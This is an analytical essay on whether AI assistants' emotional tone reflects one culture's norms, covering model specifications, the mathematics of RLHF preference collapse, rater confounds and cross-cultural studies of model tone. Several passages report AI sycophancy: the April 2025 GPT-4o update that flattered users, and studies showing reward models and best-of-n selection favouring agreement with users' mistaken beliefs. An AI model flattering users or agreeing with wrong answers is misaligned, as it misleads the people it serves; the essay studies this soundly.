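Written guidance affects every user, so a few writers can have more influence than many raters. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude both call for warmth, but they differ in what they add to it.

OpenAI wants its assistant to be hopeful and empathetic by default. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, lists calm alongside warmth among the traits Anthropic hopes Claude will have, and its remark about the high bar for expressing feelings at work also favours restraint. As described, Claude's register is therefore closer to low-arousal positive states. But neither company's document specifies a level of arousal, and "warm" could describe both the excited and the calm reply about the exam. That level therefore depends on the examples in the training data and the people or models that rate replies.

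OpenAI has revised the Model Spec repeatedly, most recently in August 2026. Its *Model Release Notes* summarize four revisions since September 2025. One added a section on supporting people's ties to the wider world, which discourages language that could make users emotionally reliant on the assistant. Two others added guidance for conversations with teenagers. The summaries mention age, distress and loneliness, but not culture. OpenAI evidently accepts that the right relationship depends on who the user is, but it has applied this more explicitly to teenagers than to people from different cultures.

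OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) does leave room for local differences in tone. In it, the company commits not to let personalization or localization override any principle ranked above a guideline. Tone defaults are guidelines, so a Japanese version of ChatGPT could be more reserved without breaking the rules. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) also left whatever the rules don't settle to users and to developers who build on its models. A bank in Lagos or a school in Lima can therefore write its own instructions about tone, but most people who use ChatGPT itself get OpenAI's default.

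Anthropic addresses culture more directly in its constitution, where it asks Claude to help people on their own terms and to be wary of flattening the world's diversity. This is a reason not to impose one emotional style on everyone, but it doesn't specify how expressive Claude should be in a particular culture, such as when congratulating someone in Seoul.

Few people write these documents, but OpenAI has started to consult others. In pilot studies, about 1,000 people reviewed how its models behaved and proposed rules, and OpenAI used some of what it learned. It also made some of its September 2025 changes in response to public input. Consultation can widen the range of views on tone, but only if the organizers ask about it, because people invited to discuss an AI's rules will probably raise politics and safety first.

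### When OpenAI changed the tone for everyone

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o. By the company's account, automated tests had looked good and the small group of users who tried the model had liked it. OpenAI launched it despite expert testers' misgivings and began to withdraw it three days later. The company later explained that a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks had weakened the main one, which had been holding flattery in check. Although the main fault was not tone, the episode shows how quickly the approval of a small trial group can change an assistant's manner for hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI conceded at the time that no single default could suit users in every culture.

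In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default for all logged-in users, and many complained that it was cold and that they missed GPT-4o. The company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days, then made GPT-5 warmer with small touches such as "Good question". These changes responded to the users who complained. Users who preferred the more formal manner had less reason to write in, and nobody asked them before the default changed again.

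OpenAI has kept adjusting the default since then. The table lists the changes to everyday tone described in its release notes from January to May 2026.

| Date | Model | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 22 January | GPT-5.2 Instant | More conversational, and better at adapting its tone to the context |
| 10 February | GPT-5.2 Instant | More measured and grounded |
| 3 March | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer caveats and less overly declarative phrasing |
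| 16 March | GPT-5.3 Instant | Better tone in follow-ups, and fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…" |
| 28 May | GPT-5.5 Instant | More natural in everyday conversation |

The first two changes were 19 days apart. No national culture changes its emotional norms that quickly, so the default can't simply be one country's norm, passed to the model by its raters. It looks more like the result of one company repeatedly deciding which complaints to act on. OpenAI is American, and its staff may well judge tone by American standards, but in the notes it gives no country, language or culture as a reason for any of these changes. It describes the 3 March update as a direct response to user feedback, without saying which users. People who dislike the result can choose another style in the settings, but they can no longer go back to GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026.

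## How training can turn mixed preferences into one register

A company can change an assistant's manner by acting on complaints, but a default register can also emerge without anyone choosing it. Premise 4 is that training turns raters' preferences into one default. This can happen even when raters disagree, because under the mathematics of RLHF a modest majority can decide almost every reply.

### From choices to scores

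Most reward models rest on the *Bradley-Terry model*, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each reply has a score, its reward, and the chance that a rater picks reply A over reply B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards, and exp(z) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power z. The chance that a rater picks A is 50% when the rewards are equal, 73% when the gap r(A) − r(B) is 1, and 88% when it is 2. Conversely, if raters pick A in a share p of comparisons, the gap is ln(p / (1 − p)), where ln is the natural logarithm.

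The formula has no term for who is choosing. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that the model assumes all raters share the same underlying preferences. Raters who all waver between two replies therefore produce the same rewards as two camps that firmly disagree, as long as each reply gets the same overall share of choices in both cases.

### How a modest majority becomes a near-certainty

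Developers then train the assistant to earn high rewards. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) imagine that 51% of raters prefer one of two replies. That reply has a slightly higher reward, so a model that maximizes only reward will choose that reply every time.

In practice developers also subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, partly because a model that chases reward too hard finds flaws in the reward model. The penalty is a number β (beta) times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. The best solution to this trade-off is

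π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

- x is the user's message and y is a possible reply.
- π₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gives reply y to message x, and π(y | x) is the same probability after training.
- r(x, y) is the reward for that reply.
- β sets the weight of the penalty. A small β lets training move the model further.
- Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

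*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one reply to another no longer improves the total, so r(x, y) − β × ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) is the same for every reply. Solving for π gives the formula.

Now take the excited and calm replies to "I passed my exam", and suppose that the rater pool contains two groups. Group 1 is 80% of the pool and prefers the excited reply 65% of the time. Group 2 is the other 20% and prefers it 35% of the time. The pooled preference for the excited reply is

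0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.59,

which gives a reward gap of ln(0.59 / 0.41) = 0.364. If the starting model gives the two replies equally often, the trained model's odds of giving the excited one are exp(0.364 / β) to 1. The table shows the resulting percentages for this pool and for three others with the same two groups in different proportions.

| Group 1's share of the pool | Raters' choices for the excited reply | Trained model, β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
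|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 59% | 59% | 67% | 97% |
| 60% | 53% | 53% | 56% | 77% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 41% | 41% | 33% | 3% |

In the first row, raters choose the calm reply 41% of the time, but at β = 0.1 the model gives it only 3% of the time. Swapping the sizes of the groups reverses the result, even though no rater's preferences change. The makeup of the pool determines which reply the model favors. A smaller β makes the model favor that reply more strongly and also makes the pool's makeup matter more. Cutting group 1 from 80% to 60% moves the raters' choices by 6 percentage points but the model's replies by about 20.

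The result also depends on the starting model. If it gives the excited reply only 10% of the time, training on the first pool raises that share to 14% at β = 1 and 81% at β = 0.1.

According to Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1. The last column of the table is therefore the most realistic, and even that is a mild case. For two replies, the formula amounts to raising each one's share of the raters' choices to the power 1/β, which is then between 10 and 100. With an 80/20 split and β = 0.1, the model gives the majority's reply 99.9999% of the time.

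However, the effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward is equivalent to halving β. The formula also describes an endpoint that real training only approximates, because developers have limited data and often stop early.

A more important limit for premise 4 is that the formula applies to each message separately. If only Japanese raters judge replies to Japanese messages, the model could learn a calm register for those and an excited one for English. The theory predicts a single register only where people with different tastes judge replies to the same messages, or where the reward model applies what it learned from one language to others. An English message about an exam could come from Manila or Manchester, and its wording may not show which register the user would prefer.

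### What causes the collapse

Xiao and colleagues use the term *preference collapse* for the extreme case in which a model virtually disregards minority preferences. They trace it to the starting model and show that it can happen even if the rewards reflect the raters' preferences perfectly and β is 1. Suppose 59% of raters prefer the calm reply, but the starting model gives the excited one 99% of the time. After training at β = 1, the model still gives the excited reply 98.6% of the time. Its register then comes from pretraining or from the example replies, even though most raters prefer the other one.

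Xiao and colleagues tested how lopsided real models are by drawing pairs of replies from two small ones, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The starting model usually gave one reply a far higher probability than the other, while the reward model's preferences were more even. The researchers suspect that length is partly responsible, because a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so longer texts tend to be less probable. This is weaker evidence about register than it looks, because a model's register depends on the total probability of all its excited replies and of all its calm ones. Those totals may be balanced even when the probabilities of any two particular replies are not.

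Researchers disagree about the cause of the collapse. Slocum and colleagues attribute it to the KL penalty, because the single number β controls both how closely the model stays to its starting point and how varied its replies are. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to maximising average reward, which the penalty only counteracts. The formula fits the second account better, since a heavier penalty always moves the model back towards its starting probabilities, and with no penalty the collapse is total. But Slocum and colleagues are right that a developer can't use β to add variety without also keeping the model closer to its starting point.

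*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) is consistent with both accounts. It concludes that a concentrated set of replies is the optimal solution to the training objective developers set, because equal increases in reward multiply a reply's odds by the same factor. A better training algorithm would only reach that solution more reliably.

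Several teams have changed the training objective. Xiao and colleagues replaced the usual penalty with a term that rewards variety, which reduced the mismatch between the model's preferences and the reward model's by 29% in Llama and 41% in OPT. Slocum and colleagues made variety separately adjustable. A conventionally trained model kept reusing the same name when asked for stories about a doctor, while their version varied the names more.

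Variety in register could be a nuisance, unlike variety in doctors' names, which is harmless. A model that matched the first pool exactly would give the excited reply to a random 59% of messages, so the same user might get a party emoji on Monday and quiet congratulations on Tuesday. To show who would gain in the two-group example, the table gives the chance that a person receives the reply they would have picked.

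| | Model matches the pool (59% excited) | Model after collapse (97% excited) |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 53% | 64% |
| Group 2 | 47% | 36% |
| Everyone | 52% | 59% |

Collapse into one register suits more people on average than random variety would, but it repeatedly disappoints the same people, who may be in the minority on other things as well. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes a user with minority tastes in formality, detail and communication style, who gets a model that is wrong on all three. Random variety would spread the disappointment more evenly, but it wouldn't give anyone a register that fits.

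Favouring the majority can also be right. If the raters who chose the calm reply had mostly been careless, training a model to almost never give it would correct their errors, and Slocum and colleagues accept that some overweighting of the majority helps for this reason. But careless judgements don't always cancel out. In Ghafouri and colleagues' study of harm ratings, the inconsistent raters were also more permissive on average, so they made the pooled verdict more permissive.

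### Strong dislikes and mild preferences

The example so far leaves out how strongly each user prefers one reply to the other. Suppose 80% of users find the excited reply slightly nicer than the calm one and gain 1 point each from it, while 20% find it so grating that they lose 10 points each. The average effect is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2 points, so the calm reply is better overall. But the excited reply wins 80% of comparisons, so a reward model trained on these comparisons will score it higher.

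Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, analyse mixed preferences as a problem of *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. They prove that a standard reward model ranks replies by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others. In their example, an assistant for college applicants learns to leave out information about grants for poor students because most of its raters are well off and find that information mildly unhelpful.

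Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the ranking by average benefit. The ranking learned from comparisons matches it when the hidden differences between raters affect every reply in the same way. That condition probably fails for register, since people are likely to differ more over a row of exclamation marks than over a plain sentence. They add that giving extreme preferences less weight can be an advantage, because a model that catered to whoever felt most strongly could be dangerous.

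Their remedy is a reward model that outputs a range of scores for each reply instead of a single number. They tested it on Anthropic's data, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version of the model, differences between replies explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the researchers mixed the two without labels. A developer could use the same measure to check whether excited replies divide raters.

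Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much pooling people's preferences can reduce average satisfaction in the worst case. They describe the reward model as fitting a "mythical user" whose tastes best explain everyone's choices. If people who find one reply perfect and another worthless pick the first about 99% of the time, and each person supplies one comparison, no training method can guarantee more than about 39% of the best achievable average satisfaction, however many raters take part. Standard RLHF can do much worse. Real disagreements about tone may be milder than these worst cases.

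Timing raters is one way to measure how strongly they feel. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses a model in which people with strong preferences choose faster. It proves that, under its assumptions, choices and response times together can recover the average preference of a mixed, anonymous pool of raters. In that average, someone who hates party emoji would count for more than someone who barely notices them.

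### What raters reward when they seem to reward warmth

Real votes come close to the 59% in the example. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025) sorted replies on the voting site by tone and compared how often each tone won. The last column of the table applies the formula to these votes, assuming a starting model that uses both tones equally often.

| Comparison | Share of votes | Share of replies after training at β = 0.1 |
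|---|---|---|
| Positive over neutral | 58.6% | 97% |
| Very positive over neutral | 63.7% | 99.6% |
| Very positive over positive | 55.0% | 88% |

These votes don't show that people prefer excitement to calm. An AI model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, sorted the replies, and its instructions defined "very positive" as enthusiastic and excited but put "calm" under "neutral", along with factual replies showing minimal emotion. A warm, quiet reply had no category of its own. The number of emoji hardly affected the results and, if anything, counted slightly against a reply. Arena, as the site is now called, warns that positive replies may also be better replies.

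Length is the most obvious confound. When LMArena estimated the effects of several features together, the coefficient for length was about eight times the one for a very positive tone, though that ratio depends on how the analysts scaled each feature. When they left length and formatting out of the analysis, the apparent effect of a very positive tone was about 50% larger. Some of the apparent preference for warmth thus seems to be a preference for length and layout. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) had already found that adjusting for length and formatting changed the site's rankings.

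Reward models can exaggerate such habits. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined data used to train several popular reward models. When only one of two replies had list-style formatting, people chose it 65.5% of the time. The researchers then rewrote replies to increase one feature at a time, such as length, jargon or agreement with the user, and compared people's choices with the reward models' scores. Across five features, more of a feature correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12) but positively with the reward models' (0.36).

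Their test of sycophancy also shows how hard it is to separate agreement from enthusiasm. The sample reply with added sycophancy, to a question about exercise, includes the line "It's truly amazing how perfectly exercise aligns with optimal health outcomes". It is more flattering than the original reply but also much more excited, so if a reward model scored it higher, either quality could be the reason.

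Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how training magnifies a preference for agreement. They took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with public reward models. For 30% to 40% of the prompts, agreement scored higher on average. They then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As they drew more replies, the one they kept agreed with the user more often on the prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the rest. They suggest that raters may choose agreeable replies because these feel more emotionally supportive, even when the raters don't share the user's mistaken belief.

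The same experiment would work for register, with 64 excited and 64 calm replies of equal length and content. Without it, nobody can tell how much of an assistant's cheerfulness comes from raters' emotional norms. If raters pick cheerful replies because those replies are longer or more agreeable, correcting for length might change the register much more than hiring raters from other cultures would.

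A side-by-side comparison also measures first impressions. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) notes that this format tends to favour assertive or rhetorically striking replies, and an excited reply easily looks better than a calm one beside it. But a rater reads "Huge congratulations!!!" once, while a user may get something like it several times a day. The five-day physician experiment gave only a hint that people take longer to appreciate a calm tone.

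### Whether a compromise would suit everyone

A single default might do little harm if it falls between excited and calm. A moderately warm reply, such as "Congratulations, that's great news!", might satisfy nearly everyone.

The best single register for people with mixed preferences depends on how they react to one that is slightly wrong for them. Put registers on a scale from 0 (calm) to 1 (excited), and suppose that 80% of people want 1 and 20% want 0. If dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance, so that small misses hardly matter and large ones matter a lot, the best single register is 0.8, well towards the majority's side. It gives an average dissatisfaction of 0.16, compared with 0.20 for full excitement and 0.25 for the halfway point. If dissatisfaction grows in proportion to distance, the best single register is 1, and compromise has no advantage.

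For training to produce the compromise, raters must also see replies of that kind and choose them often enough. If everyone always picks the reply closer to their ideal, 80% will choose full excitement over 0.8, and the reward model will rank 0.8 second even though it is the better compromise. The compromise can rank first if people choose almost at random between replies that suit them about equally well, because the larger group then splits nearly evenly while the smaller group consistently chooses the compromise.

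*Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out that it is unclear what pooled choices measure when several replies are acceptable. A rater who would be happy with either tone still has to pick one. LMArena's narrow 55% preference for very positive over positive replies could reflect that kind of tolerance. If so, enthusiasts would lose little with a moderate register.

The survey of 15,000 people by Zhang and colleagues offers some support for compromise, though it concerned values rather than tone. Participants chose among a default reply, two replies at opposite poles and a balanced one, and in every country their scores clustered around "balanced". But many people in each country clearly favoured one pole. The scores were averages over many prompts, so someone who chose each pole half the time would look as moderate as someone who always chose the balanced reply.

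## What emotional register do current models show?

Training could give an assistant one emotional register everywhere, or a different one for each language and kind of message. Researchers have measured the emotional norms of finished models in many ways, but few have looked at how an assistant talks to its users. Their experiments mix three tasks.

| Task | Example | What the answer shows |
|---|---|---|
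| Simulating a person | "You are a Mexican student who has passed an exam. How strongly would you show pride?" | What the model associates with Mexican students |
| Advising a person | "I passed and my friend failed. Should I hide how happy I am?" | Which display rule the model recommends |
| Replying as the assistant | "I passed my exam." | The assistant's own register |

Results from one task may not carry over to another. A reserved novelist can write an exuberant character, and can urge a friend to talk about feelings the novelist would keep private. Premise 4 is about the assistant's own register, so only the last task tests it directly.

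### Simulating a person

*Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* gave a version of the ideal-affect questionnaire to GPT-4o, from OpenAI, and ERNIE 4.5, from the Chinese company Baidu. The prompt, which named no country, told each model to imagine being a person and to rate how often it would ideally like to have each of 39 feelings. Each model answered 100 times in English and 100 times in Chinese.

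ERNIE gave high arousal positive states an average rating of 4.65, and GPT-4o gave them 4.00. If models inherited the ideals of their makers' country, GPT-4o should have rated excitement higher. ERNIE also rated calm states higher. In free descriptions of an ideal state, ERNIE used 1.88 excited words per answer and GPT-4o used 0.06. The difference in excitement ratings has a Cohen's d of 1.85, almost six times the difference between European Americans and East Asians and in the opposite direction. The size means little, though, because one model's repeated answers vary much less than the answers of different people.

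English prompts raised the models' ratings of excitement by 0.40 and of calm by 0.21, a relative shift in the American direction. But calm was already rated so close to the top of the scale that it had little room to rise. In English, ERNIE gave calm states the maximum of 5 in all 100 runs. We therefore can't tell from these ratings whether English brings out an American ideal.

The researchers attribute this to RLHF, which they argue replaces any cultural ideal with a "service persona" that gives everything pleasant the highest possible rating. They may be right, but they didn't test a model without RLHF. If a base model gave the same ratings, that would refute their explanation.

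In the same study, OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and Baidu's iRAG-1.0 generated illustrations of success. DALL-E 3 produced more excited images (113 against 79) and far fewer calm ones (2 against 41), as research on ideal affect would predict. Two other systems answered the questionnaire, so it isn't clear whether the pictures and the ratings differ because of the medium or the model.

*Expressing Social Emotions* compared six models' ratings with Salvador and colleagues' human data from the United States, Mexico and Chile. The models were GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1, Phi 4, Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 32B. Each model played a person from one of the three countries and rated how strongly they would show an emotion when discussing a situation, such as success in an exam, with friends and family. The researchers repeated each question 190 times.

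When playing European Americans, all six models expressed engaging emotions, such as closeness, more than disengaging ones, such as pride. The human result was the reverse.

One table in the paper lists anger as engaging and guilt as disengaging, while the text and the definitions taken from the human study have them the other way round, which could affect this result. The error is probably confined to the table, because the researchers also ran their analysis on the human data and recovered the original findings, which would be unlikely with the labels swapped. Either way, it doesn't affect the results for pleasant emotions, where Latin Americans favoured closeness over pride by a wider margin than European Americans did, and five of the six models reversed this difference.

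The researchers also gave each model an overall score, from −9 if it reversed every human pattern to +9 if it matched them all. The six models scored between 1 and 4. For these scores, the models played Mexicans and Chileans in Spanish. When the researchers switched those prompts to English, every model's score rose, with Gemini's going from 2 to 6. A developer who uses Spanish to bring out Latin American norms could therefore get a worse match than with English.

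A model's apparent beliefs about a culture depend heavily on how someone asks about them. Gemini and DeepSeek matched the human data, in which Latin Americans were more expressive than European Americans, only when the researchers asked directly which of two people would be more expressive. Gemini then picked the Latin American 86% of the time and DeepSeek 82%, but both had rated the European American as more expressive when they played the two separately. Qwen showed the opposite pattern, rating Latin Americans as more expressive when it played the two separately but picking them only 2% of the time in direct comparisons.

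The models' answers also varied too little. People answering as themselves spread their ratings over the equivalent of about five of the scale's six points, used equally often, while models given the European American persona used the equivalent of fewer than three. On average, one model's ratings correlated .72 with another's but only .47 with people's, so the models portrayed emotional expression similarly but not especially accurately.

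Turdubaeva and Lee (2026), in *Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution*, tested whether a line about nationality changes how models interpret an emotional event. They used 5,250 descriptions that students in 15 countries wrote in the 1990s, each labelled with the emotion the writer felt. Six models judged each event 15 times, once as a person from each country.

Most models identified between 70% and 76% of the emotions correctly, whichever nationality they played. The writer's country mattered more than the model's persona. Events from China and Zambia were the hardest for every model, with average accuracy as low as 46% for Mistral. Playing a Chinese person didn't reliably help with the Chinese events, since Mistral did slightly better on them as a Brazilian. All the descriptions were in English, but most were translated, so translation may account for some of the difficulty. But a model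 that mistakes a Chinese student's shame for sadness would probably choose the wrong reply even if it had the right register for each emotion.

### Advising a person

Advice can spread an emotional norm even when the assistant's own tone is neutral. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* converted statements from psychological questionnaires into 2,262 dilemmas, each with two possible actions. For example, a statement about keeping emotions to oneself became a choice between hiding a feeling and showing it. Ten people judged each dilemma. Twenty-five models were told to recommend one action, and each answered every dilemma 20 times in its own words.

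When the human raters split evenly, the average model still made the same recommendation more than 91% of the time. When the researchers compared one answer from each of ten models from different families, the answers agreed more than 83% of the time. This agreement is the best evidence that separate companies' training leads to a common norm, so a user who dislikes one assistant's advice will usually get the same advice from the next. The models were told to choose, which probably exaggerates the effect, since many would otherwise have said that it depends.

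The models also sometimes disagreed with a large majority of raters. In some groups of dilemmas where at least eight of the ten raters agreed, even the strongest models recommended the less popular action 15% to 20% of the time. In one dilemma, a manager whose team was panicking about layoffs asked whether to admit to being just as scared. Nine of the ten raters advised staying composed, but Claude Sonnet 4 advised admitting the fear because "authentic vulnerability during crisis builds deeper trust".

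The researchers suggest that models tend to encourage emotional expression where people favour composure. They illustrate this with this one case, but another of their examples points the other way. When a user found out that a colleague was spreading lies about their work, Gemini 3 Flash advised letting it go to keep the peace, while 80% of raters would have confronted the colleague. The researchers have published their data, so someone could count how often models recommend showing a feeling that people would hide, and how often they recommend hiding one that people would show.

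Most of the raters were American or British, so the advice to the frightened manager can't simply reflect what Americans in general think a manager should do, and it sounds more like advice from a leadership book.

The raters' choices count against premise 1, that cultures differ in the expressiveness they favour. On dilemmas about regulating emotion, raters from the United States chose the action that showed more regulation 46% of the time, raters from England 50%, and everyone else 48%. On dilemmas about empathy, all three groups chose the more empathic action 42% of the time. In Yeung and colleagues' survey, by contrast, British students reported expressing positive emotions much less often than American students did. Perhaps people who show their feelings differently still give each other similar advice. The evidence covers little beyond these two countries, because raters from everywhere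 else supplied about 7% of the judgements. "Regulating emotion" is also a broad category, covering both asking others for help and keeping a straight face.

The study found that models' self-reports are a poor guide to the advice they give. When asked to rate their agreement with the statements behind the dilemmas, all 25 models scored in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness. But most of them recommended the impulsive action more than half the time when human opinion was divided. If a model's ratings don't predict its advice on the same subject, GPT-4o's rating of excitement as an ideal is weak evidence about how it would congratulate someone.

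### The assistant's own tone

*REGARD* measured the tone of 19 models' answers when asked in Russian what they thought of 500 people, places, events and groups from the former Soviet Union. A separate model scored each answer for valence and arousal from 0 to 1. Average arousal ranged from 0.34 to 0.58, and average valence from 0.61 to 0.76.

A model's home country did not predict its tone. The Russian model YandexGPT had the lowest arousal, but two other Russian models, GigaChat (0.51) and T-pro (0.53), were in the most expressive group, together with Google's Gemma (0.57), the French Ministral (0.57) and the Chinese GLM (0.58). On the 1988 earthquake in Armenia, YandexGPT wrote about the importance of earthquake safety and the lessons of the past, while Gemma wrote about a colossal catastrophe and a wound that has not healed. The judge gave both answers very low valence but scored arousal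 at 0.60 for YandexGPT and 0.95 for Gemma.

The best predictor of low arousal was how often a model gave generic answers (r = −.81). The judge classed 55% of YandexGPT's answers as generic, compared with 1% of GLM's. A model can therefore seem reserved because it avoids taking positions on sensitive subjects, rather than because of a cultural preference for calm. Excluding generic answers still left a gap of 0.14 between the least and most expressive groups, so this avoidance explains only part of the difference.

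Arousal is hard to score. Two AI judges agreed only moderately on individual answers (r = .46), and human raters did not agree well either. But the two judges ranked the 19 models in almost the same order, so the ranking is more reliable than the score of any single answer.

*AI in Mental Health* (2025) comes closer to what users ask about themselves. It examined how eight models answered questions about depression, anxiety and stress. Optimism was the dominant positive emotion, with an average score of 0.65, ranging from 0.59 for Microsoft's Copilot to 0.72 for Llama. But fear scored almost as high (0.62). An answer about anxiety has to mention anxiety, so the scores reflect both the assistant's tone and the user's topic.

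*Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models in Chinese and English. Some tasks, such as recognising a hidden emotion or the seriousness of a crisis, had correct answers. For open-ended emotional conversations, the researchers compared replies in pairs and calculated Elo ratings, in which a model gains points by beating others, as in chess. The table shows five of the models.

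| Model | Correct answers, Chinese | Correct answers, English | Conversation, Chinese | Conversation, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63% | 54% | 825 | 949 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 57% | 1,088 | 1,041 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58% | 53% | 994 | 1,079 |
| Kimi K2 | 52% | 47% | 1,214 | 1,263 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 54% | 50% | 1,252 | 1,080 |

GPT-5 came second on the Chinese questions with correct answers but last in Chinese conversation, where Doubao, from the Chinese company ByteDance, came first. GPT-5 also came eighth of nine in English, and in both languages it was last on how natural its replies sounded and how well they matched the user's emotion. Lv and colleagues infer that GPT-5 understands Chinese emotions but still talks in an English way. Its poor results in English make this doubtful and fit better with the complaints in August 2025 that GPT-5 was cold.

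Doubao is better evidence for local tuning, since it ranked first in Chinese but only fifth in English. Kimi, which is also Chinese, did well in both languages, so a model's origin alone doesn't determine how well it does in each language.

The replies that did well in Chinese were expressive and personal. When one user described hiding under the covers while their parents argued about divorce, Gemini offered "a hug, a tight hug" and said how helpless and scared the user must feel. Lv and colleagues praise this reply for sounding like a close friend. Another user had prepared an anniversary dinner, and her husband came home late without a present. Doubao pointed out that he had remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife, while GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings and then listed possible solutions. The success of the more personal replies fits the wish for connection with AI that Ge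 and colleagues found among Chinese respondents.

Lv and colleagues also found that replies with stock phrases such as "I understand how you feel" got lower ratings. So a reply can contain plenty of emotional language and still seem cold, which is a problem for studies that measure tone by counting words.

Word counts are more informative when the topic stays the same, as it does in editing. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), researchers counted the emotional words in people's essays before and after models revised them. The models increased positive language by 37% to 54% and negative language by 24% to 38%. When people revised the essays themselves, the changes were typically under 5%.

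### What happens when the language changes

Premise 5 is that neither changing the language nor adding a cultural prompt undoes the default. Won and Hu come closest to testing this on tone in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026). They gave eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, 600 questions about work, friends, relationships and family from an English-language advice forum. In one condition, the models received and answered the questions in one of 12 other languages, such as Korean. In the other, they received the questions in English and answered in English as a native speaker of one of those languages.

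The researchers translated the first condition's answers into English before comparing them with the persona answers. GPT-4o scored how openly each answer conveyed feeling, and a word-counting program measured positive tone. The persona answers used more positive words and more words about friendship and belonging, but GPT-4o rated them less emotionally expressive and less attentive to other people's feelings than the translated answers.

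One question came from someone whose boyfriend always responds to criticism with "I didn't mean to". When GPT-5.5 wrote in Korean, it suggested a reply that included "I hope you won't hear my feedback as an attack". When it wrote in English in the persona of a Korean speaker, it suggested telling him to take responsibility and warning him that otherwise "we're not solving anything". Models using personas also recommended confrontation more often when they had to choose a course of action.

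Since the two methods produce different tones, they can't both match what Koreans would say, and perhaps neither does. Won and Hu did not compare the answers with those of native speakers. Translation into English removes some of the most important signals of tone, such as the Korean verb endings that mark respect and closeness, so the study may miss a large part of how the register changes. The dilemmas came from an English-language forum, so they may be more typical of some cultures than others.

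Other evidence suggests that models' defaults differ somewhat between languages. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, recorded the internal activity of Qwen3-32B when it answered as an assistant and when it played other characters. The difference between the two gives a direction that represents the assistant in each language. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, similarity to English ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish, while two separate measurements in English had a similarity of 0.97. Similarity was generally greater for languages with more text on the web, which suggests that it depends more on the amount of data than on culture. Chinese was an exception, at 0.62, despite being one of the languages with the most text. Yoo and colleagues did not measure emotional tone, so these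 differences may have little to do with how warm the assistant sounds.

Models may use the same emoji for different feelings in different languages. Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), in *Two Emojis of Difference*, had eight models summarise the feeling of 17,100 Bangla, English and Hindi sentences in one to five emoji. The models used almost the same set of emoji in all three languages, but a program trained to identify a sentence's emotion from its emoji in one language did much worse in another. The sentences were not translations of one another, so differences in subject matter could explain some of the drop.

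The models also differed in how many emoji they used, from an average of 2.6 for Grok 4 Fast to almost 5 for Gemma 3. Three fluent Bangla speakers rated the results for a sample of the Bangla sentences on a five-point scale. One added about a third of a point for each extra emoji, another added much less, and the third added nothing. Differences between raters explained 22% of the variation in scores, while differences between models explained less than 1%. Three people can't represent Bangla speakers, but their disagreement suggests that developers can't infer which register a particular user wants from language alone.

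Changing the language clearly has some effect, but nobody has shown that it reliably moves an assistant towards the local norm. *Tears or Cheers?* found the tendency towards high-arousal emotions in every language it tested, with the most erratic predictions in languages such as Arabic and Swahili. The newest models in any of this research are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. No comparable measurements seem to exist for models released since mid-2026, and results for OpenAI's older models may no longer apply because the company frequently adjusts ChatGPT's tone.

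### Whether the norm is American

The evidence doesn't show that models have simply absorbed American norms. If they had, they should portray Americans accurately, but they reversed a basic pattern in how European Americans express emotion. Responses from GPT-4o, an American model, should also place more value on excitement than those from ERNIE, a Chinese model, but they placed less.

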